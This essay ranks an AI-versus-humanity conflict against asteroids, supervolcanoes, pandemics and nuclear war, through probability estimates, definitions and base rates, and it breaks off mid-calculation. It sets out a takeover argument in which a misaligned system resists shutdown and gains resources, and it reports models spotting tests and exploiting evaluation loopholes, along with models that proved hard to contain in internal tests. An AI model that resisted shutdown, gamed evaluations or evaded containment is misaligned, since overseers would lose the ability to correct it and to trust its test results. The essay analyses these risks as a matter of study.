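# Ranking a war between machines and humanity against natural catastrophes and other long-term threats

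## What is being ranked, and what a ranking is for

The study of global catastrophic risk covers events that could seriously harm people all over the world, such as a large asteroid impact, a supervolcanic eruption, a pandemic or a nuclear war. Over the last two decades, many authors have added a newer threat, that artificial intelligence (AI) systems could act against human interests and kill much of humanity or take control from it. Governments, foundations and researchers have limited money and attention, so they have to decide which threats come first. Some rank them openly in a table of probabilities, but most do so implicitly through what they fund.

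Researchers can count past impacts, eruptions and epidemics. Nuclear weapons have existed only since the 1940s, so their record is short. A conflict between machines and humanity has never happened, but it ranks first on several lists, sometimes by a wide margin.

### Three kinds of disaster

*Global catastrophe*, the loosest term in use, means an event that does serious harm worldwide. ÓhÉigeartaigh (2025), reviewing the field in *Extinction of the human species*, quotes two thresholds for it. One is 10 million deaths or 10 trillion dollars of damage, and the other is the loss of a tenth of the world's population. The 1918 influenza killed between 17 million and 100 million people, roughly 1 to 5% of everyone alive, so it meets the first threshold but not the second. Rose Hadshar, writing with the Forecasting Research Institute, describes a 2022 tournament in which 169 people put probabilities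 on such events. Because forecasters need a more precise definition, its organisers defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humans within five years.

*Extinction* is the end of the human species, and the tournament's organisers also counted a population below 5,000 as extinct. People live in almost every environment on Earth, so to cause extinction a disaster would have to reach nearly all of them and leave any survivors unable to feed themselves or have children.

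*Existential catastrophe* covers extinction and any other permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (Greaves 2023) gives reasons for using this wider term. A nuclear war might leave the survivors permanently at subsistence level, without technological civilisation. A totalitarian regime might use advanced technology to control the whole world permanently. In both cases humanity would survive but lose most of its potential. On Greaves's account, the end of *Homo sapiens* also need not be a catastrophe, for example if the species evolved into a successor just as intelligent and sentient.

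The distinction matters a great deal for AI. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) separates extinction from permanent disempowerment, in which people lose meaningful influence over where civilisation is heading and have no realistic way to get it back, though they may stay alive and even prosper. Because a permanent loss of control to machines can happen without killing anyone, it would score zero on a list ordered by deaths but rank alongside extinction on a list ordered by existential catastrophe. Greaves observes that people judging a seemingly permanent takeover soon afterwards could not know for certain that it would last.

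### The five threats

The first of five threats that often appear on such lists is the impact of a large asteroid or comet. The impact of an asteroid about ten kilometres across made the Chicxulub crater 66 million years ago and is the leading explanation for the mass extinction that killed the dinosaurs. Astronomers have plotted the paths of about 95% of asteroids wider than one kilometre. Comets are harder to spot because they arrive fast from the outer solar system.

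A supervolcanic eruption would release enough ash and sulphur to dim the sun and damage harvests around the world. Some scientists once thought that the eruption of Toba, 74,000 years ago, had nearly wiped out humanity. More recent evidence makes that unlikely, and volcanologists still doubt that any single eruption could cause human extinction.

Natural pandemics are a separate item from engineered ones. Diseases that European colonists brought to the Americas killed an estimated 90% of the indigenous population, but ÓhÉigeartaigh knows of no credible work showing how a natural disease could be the primary cause of human extinction.

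Nuclear war threatens the world as a whole mainly through nuclear winter, in which smoke from burning cities blocks sunlight for years and crops fail. One modelling team estimates that a war between Russia and the United States would kill more than 5 billion people, while another expects less soot and a milder outcome. In his 2024 talk *The Precipice Revisited*, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord said that scientists knew of no way existing arsenals could cause human extinction, though he expected the arsenals to grow.

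The remaining item is a machine-versus-humanity conflict. It covers any case where AI systems themselves act against human interests on the scale described above, whether or not armies are involved. If a person uses AI to design a weapon, that counts as human misuse, which is a separate item.

### How the AI scenario is supposed to work

The usual argument runs through four steps: capable systems, goals that differ from ours, the means to act, and a failure to stop them.

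Capability here means more than skill at a task. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) summarises an argument by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, who concentrates on systems that combine advanced abilities with agentic planning (making and carrying out multi-step plans) and strategic awareness (a working understanding of their own situation and of what power would let them do).

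The second step is that such a system may, without any malice, pursue something its developers did not intend. Developers train models partly by rewarding behaviour they approve of, and a model may learn a different goal from the one they had in mind. Sienicki and Sienicki note that extra resources, continued operation and more freedom to act can help with almost any long task, so a system might resist shutdown simply because it would leave the task unfinished. They add that this claim is conditional and that a capable AI need not seek power.

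Then the system needs a way to affect the world, such as access to computers, money, infrastructure or people who will carry out its requests. The people in charge must also fail to intervene, perhaps because they notice too late. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reports that models now more often distinguish a test from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so testers could miss a dangerous capability before release.

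Evidence for one step does not carry over to the next. A model that cheats on a test is evidence for the second step and perhaps the fourth, but it doesn't show whether any system could hold on to power against organised resistance. An argument for extinction must also explain why nobody would survive, given how widely scattered human populations are. Loss of control without extinction requires less, and it can happen quietly. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines loss of control to include people passively ceding control as well as AI systems actively undermining it. In August 2026 it judged current capabilities still insufficient for a loss of control, but acknowledged that systems already use limited abilities of this kind in some scenarios. It described assessing the risk as "much more of a predictive pursuit than an empirical science".

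### Ord's table

Ord's 2020 book on threats to humanity's long-term potential, *The Precipice*, includes a table of his best guesses at the chance that each would cause an existential catastrophe within a hundred years. He discussed the figures in a podcast interview, *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020), and Aird (2020) put them into a database with other people's estimates. One of the other sources, a 2015 report by Pamlin and Armstrong, covers all five threats. It gives the chance, also over a hundred years, that all human life ends or that civilisation collapses and does not recover.

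| Threat | Ord | Pamlin and Armstrong |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-versus-humanity conflict (listed by Ord as "unaligned AI") | 1 in 10 | between 0 and 1 in 10 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 20,000 |
| Natural pandemic | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Supervolcanic eruption | 1 in 10,000 | about 1 in 3,300,000 |
| Asteroid or comet impact | 1 in 1,000,000 | about 1 in 770,000 |

Ord estimates the total risk from natural causes, excluding pandemics, at about 1 in 10,000. He puts the risk from unaligned AI, meaning AI whose goals conflict with human ones, at about 1 in 10, which is a thousand times higher.

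The two figures rest on different kinds of evidence. Humanity has lasted about 2,000 centuries, and a species with a 1% risk of extinction per century would have had about two chances in a billion of surviving that long. This record limits how high the natural risk could plausibly be. There is no such record for AI, and Ord reached his 1 in 10 by combining two judgements of his own. He told Wiblin and colleagues that all the entries are subjective estimates, which readers of the book need not feel compelled to accept. Beside the table, he wrote that each "could easily be a factor of 3 higher or lower". *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*, a forum essay, describes that margin as surprisingly narrow for such a subject.

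It does look narrow beside what others have written. Aird records a reply to Ord by James Fodor, who put the risk from unaligned AI at 0.05%, or 1 in 2,000, and asked readers not to take that number very seriously either. Fodor's figure is two hundred times lower than Ord's but still five times Ord's total for natural risks, so AI would still rank above nature. It would rank below nuclear war, if one keeps Ord's 1 in 1,000 for the latter.

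Even for natural hazards, estimates can differ widely. Supervolcanic eruption ties for third place in Ord's column and comes last in the other, and the two probabilities differ by a factor of more than three hundred. The figures nearly agree for asteroids, the hazard that astronomers can track.

### Probability, severity and expected loss

Ord ranks threats by the probability of a single outcome. Comparing threats that differ in size also requires their *severity*, the amount of harm each would do. *Expected loss* is probability multiplied by severity, so a 1% chance of a billion deaths and a 10% chance of 100 million deaths both have an expected loss of 10 million deaths.

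The 2022 tournament included superforecasters, people with a measured record of unusually accurate short-term forecasts. Hadshar gives their median estimates for the period to 2100: a 4% chance of a global catastrophe from nuclear weapons and 2.13% from AI, and a 0.074% chance of extinction from nuclear weapons and 0.38% from AI. Nuclear weapons therefore rank well above AI by the probability of a global catastrophe.

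Now count expected deaths. Take a world population of 8 billion, and suppose that a catastrophe short of extinction kills 800 million people, the least that qualifies. To avoid counting anything twice, subtract the chance of extinction from the chance of catastrophe:

- Nuclear war: 3.926% × 800 million + 0.074% × 8 billion ≈ 31 million + 6 million = 37 million
- AI: 1.75% × 800 million + 0.38% × 8 billion ≈ 14 million + 30 million = 44 million

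AI moves into first place, and about two thirds of its total comes from the small chance of extinction. Its lead is small enough that changing one assumption can reverse the order. If a nuclear war short of extinction would kill 1 billion people, with everything else unchanged, the nuclear total rises to about 45 million and nuclear war returns to first place. Both sums count only deaths, so a loss of control that kills no one adds nothing to the AI total.

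### What a ranking decides

People use these rankings to divide up budgets, researchers' time, regulatory effort and public attention. For example, after scientists proposed in 1980 that an asteroid impact had killed the dinosaurs, they took the danger to the US Congress, won support from both parties for a search programme, and went on to find most of the large asteroids. Work on nuclear peace and arms reduction, by contrast, has lost a major funder. According to Ord, the MacArthur Foundation had provided about 45% of all funding for this work before it pulled out, and experts had to leave the field at a time when he thought the nuclear danger was growing.

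However, a threat's rank does not determine where the next dollar should go. The tournament's organisers asked participants to divide an extra $10,000 among the risks, then the time of 100 new researchers, then $50 billion in a world that had so far spent nothing on any of them. AI received the largest share in almost every case, even from superforecasters who thought a nuclear catastrophe nearly twice as likely as an AI catastrophe. The exception came after the tournament, when superforecasters gave nuclear risk the largest share of the $50 billion. Hadshar suggests that they thought AI was underfunded at the margin but nuclear risk deserved more in total.

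In late 2026, the pressing decisions about AI are whether companies should keep training stronger models and whether they should release them. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, Axios, 24 November 2026) reports that many staff at the two companies no longer believe anyone can safely release their most powerful internal systems. More than two dozen sources told Mills that these models had proved difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests. Some insiders think the problem is fixable, and others want the companies to stop training new models entirely. OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that it may slow down or hold back even if that puts it at a disadvantage.

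Mills does not name the employees, and their fear that a model is unsafe to release is not an estimate of the probability of catastrophe. But it comes from people close to the systems, and it is relevant to the last step of the argument, whether humans could stop such a system in time. The outside estimates differ enough to support different policies. A government that accepts Ord's 1 in 10 has a case for halting the training of such models altogether, which would be much harder to defend at Fodor's 1 in 2,000.

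## Drawing up a list whose items can be compared

Ord's 1 in 10 and Fodor's 1 in 2,000 are both estimates of the risk from unaligned AI, so the gap between them is a real disagreement. But two figures often differ only because they refer to different events. Anyone drawing up a list therefore has to decide what each item is, how much harm counts and over what period before assigning probabilities.

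### One threshold and one period

*Some global catastrophic risk estimates*, a forum post by the creator of a series of forecasting questions, uses almost the same 10% threshold for a catastrophe as the 2022 tournament, but the two define extinction differently. In the post, "near extinction" means that at least 95% of people die within 25 years, which could leave 400 million of 8 billion people alive. The tournament counts an event as extinction only if fewer than 5,000 people survive.

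This difference can change the order of a list. A nuclear winter with 100 million survivors would meet the looser definition but fall far short of the stricter one. An AI system that killed everyone would meet both. Nuclear war can therefore rank higher under the looser definition.

Estimates are also hard to compare when they don't cover the same period. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (McAleese, 2022) cites a 2014 survey in which experts gave an average chance of 18% that human-level machine intelligence would cause an existential catastrophe. That figure assumes that someone builds such a machine, but not by any particular date. To compare it with Ord's, one would have to multiply it by the chance that someone builds the machine this century.

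Ord's figure also assumes that people will work hard to prevent the disaster. McAleese guesses that a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than the best human minds in nearly every field) would have carried a risk of about 50% if someone had built it in 2022, when little of that work had been done. Both numbers could be right, since they assume different levels of preparation. Asteroid estimates also rest on an unstated assumption about prevention, usually that astronomers will keep searching the sky.

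### Triggers, technologies and outcomes

The Global Challenges Foundation's *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026* covers climate change, biodiversity collapse, weapons of mass destruction, AI in military decision-making and near-Earth asteroids. This list mixes a trigger (asteroids) with technologies (AI and weapons) that cause harm only when somebody uses them or they malfunction. It also includes an outcome, biodiversity collapse, which an asteroid, a nuclear winter or a warming climate could each cause.

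The foundation's definition is broad enough to include all five items, since it covers anything, sudden or slow, that could endanger much of the world's population on several continents. Such a broad definition does no harm in a report meant to raise awareness and encourage cooperation, but it would in a ranking, because the deaths from an asteroid impact that destroyed ecosystems would belong to two items.

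The mixture is easy to miss because people use "risk" to mean different things. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, distinguishes four: an unwanted event, its cause, its probability, and its expected loss. On the foundation's list, AI is a cause and biodiversity collapse is an event. We can rank only probabilities and expected losses. Both require a specified event, such as "an asteroid strikes the Earth and more than 10% of people die within five years", and "AI" alone doesn't specify one.

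### What "AI" stands for

The AI chapter of the foundation's report, by Garcia (2025), is about armed forces that use AI to analyse intelligence and recommend actions to commanders. Garcia worries that these systems will fail in unfamiliar conditions, or that an enemy will hack them, during a crisis that moves too fast for careful human judgement. She considers AI in nuclear command and early warning the most serious long-term danger, because a false alarm there could start an unintended confrontation. Her worst case is a nuclear war, so it belongs under nuclear war on the five-threat list.

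Other publications use the label more broadly. The AI section of the World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2026* covers labour markets, society at large and military uses. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) describes six AI catastrophes: attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons made with AI's help, cyberattacks, sudden loss of control, gradual loss of control, environmental damage and geopolitical conflict. Chin also records who acts and whether they intend harm. In the weapons case, humans intend the harm and the AI works as they wish. Only the two losses of control fit a machine-versus-humanity conflict.

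*Converging Risks* (2026), a report from the Federation of American Scientists, traces part of the confusion to disagreement over who the actor is. Some people think only humans act, and AI matters because humans sell it, trust it or deploy it badly. Others look at an institution together with the AI it relies on, and a third group expects AI systems to become actors in their own right. One person may study benchmark scores while another studies failed government purchases, and both may be right about their own subject. But averaging their estimates of "AI risk" would produce a number that doesn't describe any event.

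Even a narrow definition of the AI item can fail when someone has to judge whether the event has happened. Jhrosenberg, a forecasting researcher, recalls in *All of Jhrosenberg's Comments + Replies*, a page of forum posts, that the team wanted to stay close to Ord's definition of existential catastrophe. After interviewing experts, they struggled to find satisfying criteria for an "unrecoverable dystopia", and above all for the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Deaths are much easier to count, which biases lists towards lethal versions of the AI threat.

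### Sudden takeover and slow collapse

Most writing on the subject assumes what Kasirzadeh calls *decisive* AI risk, an abrupt, large-scale event in which a superintelligence ends humanity or permanently damages it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom popularised the best-known illustration, a thought experiment about a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips. The machine kills people to stop them switching it off and turns their bodies into more paperclips.

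Kasirzadeh contrasts this with *accumulative* risk, in which many smaller disruptions weaken society over the years until a trigger causes an irreversible collapse. In her example, set in 2040, personalised propaganda has made rational public debate nearly impossible. Hijacked household devices attack power grids, and small laboratories use AI to develop deadlier pathogens. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and governments watch their citizens ever more closely. Each problem makes the others harder to fix, and a society in that state could collapse after a shock it would once have survived.

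The scenario is a thought experiment that describes a coherent route to disaster but gives no probability for it. It raises two problems for anyone making a list. First, people such as propagandists, criminals and officials cause much of the harm, so by the definition used here it is largely misuse of AI. Second, the collapse can fit under more than one heading. If the final shock is a natural pandemic that hits a society AI had already weakened, one list-maker could reasonably enter the collapse under pandemics and another under AI.

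Kasirzadeh compares the slow build-up of damage from AI to the accumulation of greenhouse gases in the atmosphere and the growth of nuclear arsenals. If the comparison holds, other threats also cause slow damage, and a fair list would have to count it for every item or for none. Counting it only for AI would move AI up the ranking only because AI was defined more broadly.

A gradual loss of control is different again, because society might go on working throughout and no collapse would mark the moment.

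### One event under two headings

Suppose an AI helps someone make a pathogen, and the resulting epidemic kills a billion people. Chin would list this under AI. A specialist in biological weapons would probably call it an engineered pandemic, and a careless list-maker would count it under both.

Even precisely defined items can overlap. The organisers of the 2022 tournament used a "but-for" test for nuclear weapons. The weapons count as a cause if, without their substantial involvement in the preceding year, the deaths would not have happened or would have been extremely unlikely. If an AI system launched the missiles, the deaths would not have happened without the AI either, so the same test would place them under both nuclear weapons and AI.

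Metaculus' *Ragnarök Question Series* (2018) suggests how large the overlap can become. Volunteer forecasters on the Metaculus website estimate, for each of several causes, the chance that a global catastrophe, if one occurs, will be due to it. If every catastrophe had exactly one cause, the answers should sum to 100%. A forum reader added them up and got 150%, and suspected overlap between AI and nuclear war and between AI and biology. Another set, with figures from different dates, comes to about 112%: 25% for AI, 23% for biotechnology, 22% for nuclear war, 20.6% for "other risks", 10% for climate change or geoengineering, 9% for natural pandemics and 2.5% for nanotechnology.

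Overlap may not explain all of the excess, because different people answer each question and their answers don't have to be consistent with one another. The Metaculus question on AI had 468 forecasters, while the one on "other risks" had 30. The totals also don't show how much of the AI figure consists of wars and epidemics.

An invented example shows what is at stake. Suppose that at most one of the following catastrophes will happen by 2100, with these probabilities:

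| Scenario | Probability | Heading, if the weapon decides | Heading, if AI takes every case that needed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| People start a nuclear war without AI | 2.0% | Nuclear war | Nuclear war |
| An AI warning system raises a false alarm and people launch missiles | 0.8% | Nuclear war | AI |
| People release a pathogen designed without AI | 1.0% | Engineered pandemic | Engineered pandemic |
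| People release a pathogen they could not have designed without AI | 1.2% | Engineered pandemic | AI |
| An AI system attacks humanity by other means | 0.9% | AI | AI |

Classifying each scenario by its weapon puts nuclear war first at 2.8%, engineered pandemics second at 2.2% and AI last at 0.9%. Classifying every scenario that needed AI under AI puts AI first at 2.9%, followed by nuclear war at 2.0% and engineered pandemics at 1.0%. The total is 5.9% either way, and the estimate for each scenario is the same. Counting the mixed cases under both headings would give 7.9%, so the shares of the 5.9% total would sum to about 134%.

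Which sorting is better depends on the decision. A government considering a halt to AI training should look at everything AI makes possible, so it should use the 2.9% figure, less any deaths that AI would prevent. A health ministry planning its vaccine stocks needs the 2.2% figure for engineered pandemics, whether a person or an AI designed the pathogen. In the five-threat list, machine conflict covers only machines that themselves act against people, so its figure is 0.9%. The false alarm is counted under nuclear war, and the human attacker with an AI assistant under the separate item for misuse. An AI system that released a pathogen on its own initiative would also count as a machine conflict.

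### Taking a threat apart

Researchers have proposed ways to break catastrophes into parts, which makes overlaps like these easier to see. Two of these methods appear in research papers collected in Beard and Hobson's *An Anthology of Global Risk* (2024).

For each threat, Shahar Avin and colleagues look for a critical system that it pushes past safe limits, a mechanism that spreads the damage around the world, and a failure to prevent or limit that damage. In a supervolcanic eruption, the critical system is the food supply, and the damage spreads through ash and sulphur in the air, which block sunlight. The failure is a lack of preparation, because nobody can stop the eruption but governments could develop foods that grow without sunlight. Avin and colleagues point out that a large asteroid impact and a nuclear war would threaten harvests in the same way, so the same foods would help against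 all three. Although the three are separate entries on a list of threats, a budget for emergency food should count them together.

Their own table includes weaponised AI, which could be a weapon in human hands. In a machine-versus-humanity conflict, an AI system might disable power grids and communications while copies of it spread through computer networks. It might succeed because engineers misread a warning, their company rushed the release and governments had not agreed on common rules. But the system might just as well attack through disease, financial markets or persuasion. An eruption follows much the same course each time, whereas "AI conflict" covers many different scenarios, so anyone who estimates it as a single item has to add up routes that nobody has fully listed.

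In another chapter of Beard and Hobson's collection, Hin-Yan Liu, Kristian Cedervall Lauta and Matthijs Maas write existential risk as hazard × vulnerability × exposure. The *hazard* is the external source of danger, *vulnerability* is a weakness in human society that makes it more likely to succumb, and *exposure* is the contact between the two. For example, an earthquake is dangerous only where buildings can collapse (vulnerability) and are in the earthquake zone (exposure).

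For an eruption, the hazard is the volcano. The vulnerabilities include the lack of a warning system for supervolcanoes and too little investment in alternative foods. Exposure depends on which farms and trade routes lie in the path of the damage, and it can matter more than the size of the eruption. Another chapter of the anthology argues that even a modest eruption could do global harm if it struck near a bottleneck in manufacturing or transport.

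Hazard, vulnerability and exposure are hard to separate for AI. The misaligned system could be classed as the hazard, flawed computer chips and weak institutions as the vulnerabilities, and the system's access to infrastructure as the exposure. But Liu, Lauta and Maas name AI among the technologies that pose existential hazards and also list misaligned AI in their table of vulnerabilities, as one that people create on purpose. The Federation of American Scientists uses a similar formula, threat × vulnerability × consequence, which has the same problem. Weak oversight of a powerful AI system is a vulnerability, but it may also be what turns the system into a threat. The parts are easier to separate for a volcanic eruption, because poor preparation can make it deadlier but cannot cause it.

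The federation describes its formula as a heuristic because the factors influence one another, so it would be a mistake to score each factor from one to ten and multiply the scores. These schemes help a list-maker find shared effects and missing scenarios, but they don't provide a probability or a rule for deciding which heading an event belongs under.

### Recurring dangers and one-off transitions

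The ranking can depend on the period it covers, even when every item is clearly defined. McAleese uses Bostrom's distinction between *state risks*, which accumulate for as long as humanity remains vulnerable, and *step risks*, which rise sharply around a single transition. Asteroid strikes and nuclear war are state risks, because each year brings another chance of disaster. McAleese treats the arrival of superintelligence as a step risk because he thinks that soon afterwards, either the catastrophe will have happened or humanity will have a well-behaved superintelligence that can remove most other dangers.

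Recurring dangers and transitions require different calculations. If a recurring danger has a probability *r* each year, the chance of at least one disaster in *T* years is 1 − (1 − *r*)^*T*. For a transition, the chance of disaster is the chance that it happens within the period multiplied by the chance that it goes catastrophically wrong if it does.

A hypothetical comparison illustrates the effect. One danger recurs with a probability of 0.1% a year. The other is a transition that, if it occurs, has a 5% chance of ending in catastrophe. The chance of the transition occurring is 5% within five years, 70% within thirty and 95% within a hundred.

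| Period | Recurring danger | Transition |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 0.5% | 0.25% |
| 30 years | 3.0% | 3.5% |
| 100 years | 9.5% | 4.75% |

The recurring danger leads over five years, falls behind over thirty and leads again over a hundred. AI compares most strongly when the period ends just after the likely date of the transition, so someone who wanted AI at the top could choose such a period without changing any estimates. Giving results for several periods shows how the ranking depends on that choice, as the tournament's organisers did by asking for forecasts to 2030, 2050 and 2100.

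McAleese uses the distinction to ask whether a delay would be worthwhile. He guesses that each year of safety research before superintelligence arrives would cut the AI risk by about one percentage point, assuming that an initial risk of 50% falls steadily to near zero over fifty years. A year's delay would also expose humanity to another year of natural hazards, which on Ord's estimates adds only 0.0001 of a percentage point. If natural hazards were the only other danger, the delay would reduce overall risk even if the benefit of research were a thousand times smaller than he guesses. McAleese acknowledges that other technologies also pose risks, and he adds these to the comparison.

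AI may well not be a step risk. Companies release new systems every few months, and if each generation brings a new chance of losing control, the danger recurs. Kasirzadeh's accumulative risk fits neither pattern well, since its yearly probability would rise as society weakened. The items also affect one another. A superintelligence that did what people wanted might learn to deflect asteroids, so the asteroid estimate for later this century depends partly on what happens with AI.

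### A test for the list

A list is ready for estimates when its author can answer yes to these questions:

- Could two people who disagree about the threat still agree, afterwards, on whether the event had happened?
- Do all the items share one threshold of harm, one period and one assumption about how hard people will work on prevention?
- Does every mixed case, such as a pathogen designed with AI, count under exactly one heading?
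- If the danger comes with a transition, does the estimate include the chance that the transition falls within the period?

The items on the five-threat list can be compared if the last one reads: "By 2100, AI systems act against human interests without a person directing them to, and more than 10% of people die within five years as a result." This wording excludes a permanent loss of control in which few people die. That outcome belongs on a second list, which ranks threats by their risk of existential catastrophe.

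## Estimating natural catastrophes from the record

Asteroids, eruptions and epidemics leave traces that people can count, so work on natural hazards usually starts from a *base rate*, which is how often a given kind of event has happened per unit of time. The base rate gives the chance of the event. An entry on the five-threat list also requires the chance that such an event would kill more than 10% of people within five years, which researchers know far less about.

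### Impacts

Craters are one record of impacts, and the Moon preserves them better than Earth because it has very little erosion. But Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) point out in *Anthropic Shadow* that scientists can't yet date many lunar craters precisely, and that most of the large ones come from a period of unusually heavy bombardment about 4 billion years ago.

Sky surveys are more direct. Astronomers count the asteroids that pass near Earth, add an allowance for those they have missed, and multiply by the chance that one such asteroid hits. The allowance matters because dark asteroids are easy to miss. With this allowance, *NEOMOD 3* (2024) puts the number of near-Earth asteroids wider than one kilometre at 830, give or take 60. Each has a roughly 0.2% chance of striking Earth in a million years, or one impact every 570,000 to 660,000 years for the whole group. In this model,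 asteroids wider than five kilometres hit about 30 times in a billion years. An earlier method gave 16 to 32.

The number of lunar craters the model implies falls between two standard counts, which is reassuring. The model does worse with small objects. Its rate for ten-metre asteroids is about a quarter of the rate that observers infer from fireballs. Estimates also differ for asteroids wider than 140 metres. *NEOMOD 3* gives about one impact every 20,000 years. *Placing the Near-Earth Object Impact Probability in Context* (2025) gives one every 11,000 years, based on a simulation of five million asteroids in which three hit Earth. If only two had hit, the interval would have been nearly 17,000 years.

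These averages overstate the danger for the coming century, because astronomers can calculate the paths of the asteroids they have found. Baum (2022) notes in *Assessing Natural Global Catastrophic Risks* that none of them is on course for Earth. At the average rate, the chance of an impact by an asteroid wider than one kilometre is about 1 in 6,000 per century. Surveys have found about 95% of these asteroids, so if the rest are no more dangerous than average, the remaining chance is about 1 in 120,000. Comets would add to that. Surveys of smaller asteroids are much less complete. Grav (2023) estimates in *The NEO Surveyor Near Earth Asteroid Known Object Model* that surveys had found 38% of those wider than 140 metres, and that NASA's planned NEO Surveyor telescope would raise the share to about 76% after five years.

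### Asteroid 2024 YR4

A single asteroid's impact probability can change within weeks. A telescope in Chile first observed 2024 YR4 on 27 December 2024. The International Asteroid Warning Network's page *2024 YR4* (2026) reports that the chance of it hitting Earth on 22 December 2032 rose above 1% in late January 2025. The network issues a notice at that level, and ESA's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 will not impact the Moon* describes this notice as the network's first. The probability later reached 3.1%, as The Asteroid News' *JWST Observations Rule Out Lunar Impact by 2024 YR4* records, and by late February it was well below 1%.

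The estimated chance that an asteroid will hit Earth can rise for weeks even though its course hasn't changed and it is going to miss. Early observations fix an orbit only roughly, leaving a long line of places where the asteroid could be on the day it passes Earth. If the line is 100 Earth-widths long and Earth lies somewhere on it, the chance of impact is about 1%. If better observations shorten the line to 32 Earth-widths and Earth is still on it, the chance rises to about 3%. Slightly more precise observations may then show that Earth is off the line, and the chance falls to zero.

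Asteroid 2024 YR4 still had a 4.3% chance of hitting the Moon when astronomers found it again with the James Webb Space Telescope in February 2026. The new observations reduced the uncertainty in its position from 700 milliarcseconds to 50. AAS Nova's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 Won’t Hit the Moon, New JWST Observations Show* (2026) reports that it will pass the Moon at a distance of 22,900 kilometres, give or take 800, and cannot hit Earth in the next 100 years. Scientific American's *Notorious asteroid 2024 YR4 won't crash into the moon after all* calls the 60-metre asteroid a "city wrecker", which makes it far too small for the five-threat list. But the same method works on large asteroids, and nothing like it exists for volcanoes or diseases.

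### Eruptions

Geologists grade explosive eruptions by the mass of material they eject, and each step in magnitude means ten times more. A super-eruption, at magnitude 8 or above, ejects at least a trillion tonnes. That is about 2,000 times as much as Iceland's Eyjafjallajökull ejected in the 2010 eruption that closed the airspace of northern Europe. The Toba eruption reached magnitude 9.1.

In *The global magnitude-frequency relationship for large explosive volcanic eruptions*, Rougier, Sparks and colleagues (2018) used a database of 1,379 eruptions from the past 100,000 years. A plain count would have been misleading because geologists had apparently rounded many magnitudes to whole numbers, and more eruptions were missing from the older parts of the record. For each size, they therefore kept only the period in which the record looked complete, usually the last 2,000 years or so, and used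 the full 100,000 years only for the very largest eruptions. They then fitted one smooth curve to all the sizes, so that data on the more common eruptions helped them estimate the rate of the rare ones.

The result was one super-eruption every 17,000 years, with a 95% interval from 5,200 to 48,000 years. An earlier study had put the figure between 45,000 and 714,000 years. The new interval doesn't allow for error in the model itself. The database held only four eruptions between magnitudes 7.5 and 8.5, and the curve implies that about eight more remain unidentified.

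Polar ice provides a separate count of large eruptions, because they release sulphur that later falls with the snow as sulphate. *Frequency of large volcanic eruptions over the past 200 000 years* (Wolff, Burke and colleagues, 2023) reports traces of 75 eruptions of magnitude 7 or more in Antarctic ice covering that period, or about one every 2,700 years. Rougier and colleagues estimate that eruptions of this size occur once every 1,200 years, with an uncertainty range of 680 to 2,100 years, which excludes the ice-based estimate. The estimates may differ because ice records sulphur rather than the erupted mass recorded by deposits, and eruptions of equal mass can release different amounts of sulphur.

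### Pandemics

The record of epidemics is harder to use, because even recent death tolls are in dispute. Baum cites a 2016 study by Fan and colleagues, who estimated a 1.6% chance each year that a pandemic kills at least 0.1% of the world's population, or about 7.8 million people today. By January 2022 the World Health Organization had officially counted 5.5 million deaths from COVID-19, which is below that threshold, but an estimate that allowed for unrecorded cases came to 12.7 million.

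A pandemic that killed 0.1% of people would still have to be a hundred times deadlier to count as a global catastrophe. Estimating the chance of one that deadly requires an assumption about how quickly pandemics become rarer as they become deadlier. If each tenfold increase in the share of people killed makes a pandemic ten times rarer, the chance of one that kills 10% is about 1.6% per century. The chance is 15% if each increase makes it only about three times rarer, and about 0.2% if each makes it about thirty times rarer. The 1918 influenza is only one case, which isn't enough to show which assumption is right.

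### From events to deaths

| Event | Average interval | Chance in a century |
|---|---|---|
| Asteroid wider than 1 km | 570,000–660,000 years | 0.016%, or about 0.0008% allowing for surveys |
| Asteroid wider than 5 km | about 33 million years | 0.0003% |
| Eruption of magnitude 8 or more | 17,000 years (5,200–48,000) | 0.6% (0.2–1.9%) |
| Pandemic killing at least 0.1% of people | about 60 years | 80% |

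None of these is the chance of a global catastrophe. Some researchers think that even a one-kilometre asteroid would not cause one. Impacts that raise enough dust and sulphur to seriously disrupt plant growth happen perhaps once every 15 million years.

The uncertainty is greater for eruptions. One climate model of Toba produced cooling of 8 to 17°C, and a later one less than 4°C in the parts of Africa where people lived. A discussion of the forum post *supervolcanoes tail risk has been exaggerated* is mainly about whether cooling might level off at about 1.5°C however large the eruption. A critic replies that tree rings show more cooling than that after a smaller eruption around the year 540. Baum adds that nobody has studied how large an eruption would have to be to bring down civilisation.

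If one super-eruption in ten would kill more than 10% of people, the chance of a volcanic catastrophe is about 0.06% per century. If only one in a hundred would, the chance is 0.006%. Nobody has the data to choose between these guesses. They differ by a factor of ten, while each end of the geologists' interval is only about a factor of three from the central estimate. The 2022 tournament filled gaps like this with forecasters' judgement.

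### What 200,000 years of survival rules out

Another approach is to estimate the risk from all natural hazards together, including any that nobody has discovered. In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) estimated how high this risk could be, given that *Homo sapiens* has lasted at least 200,000 years.

Let *p* be the chance of extinction from natural causes in any one year, and assume that it stays constant. The chance of surviving one year is 1 − *p*, and the chance of surviving 200,000 in a row is (1 − *p*)^200,000. For small *p* this is very close to exp(−200,000*p*). The higher *p* is, the luckier humanity must have been:

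- If *p* is 1 in 87,000, the chance of surviving this long is exp(−2.3), or about 10%.
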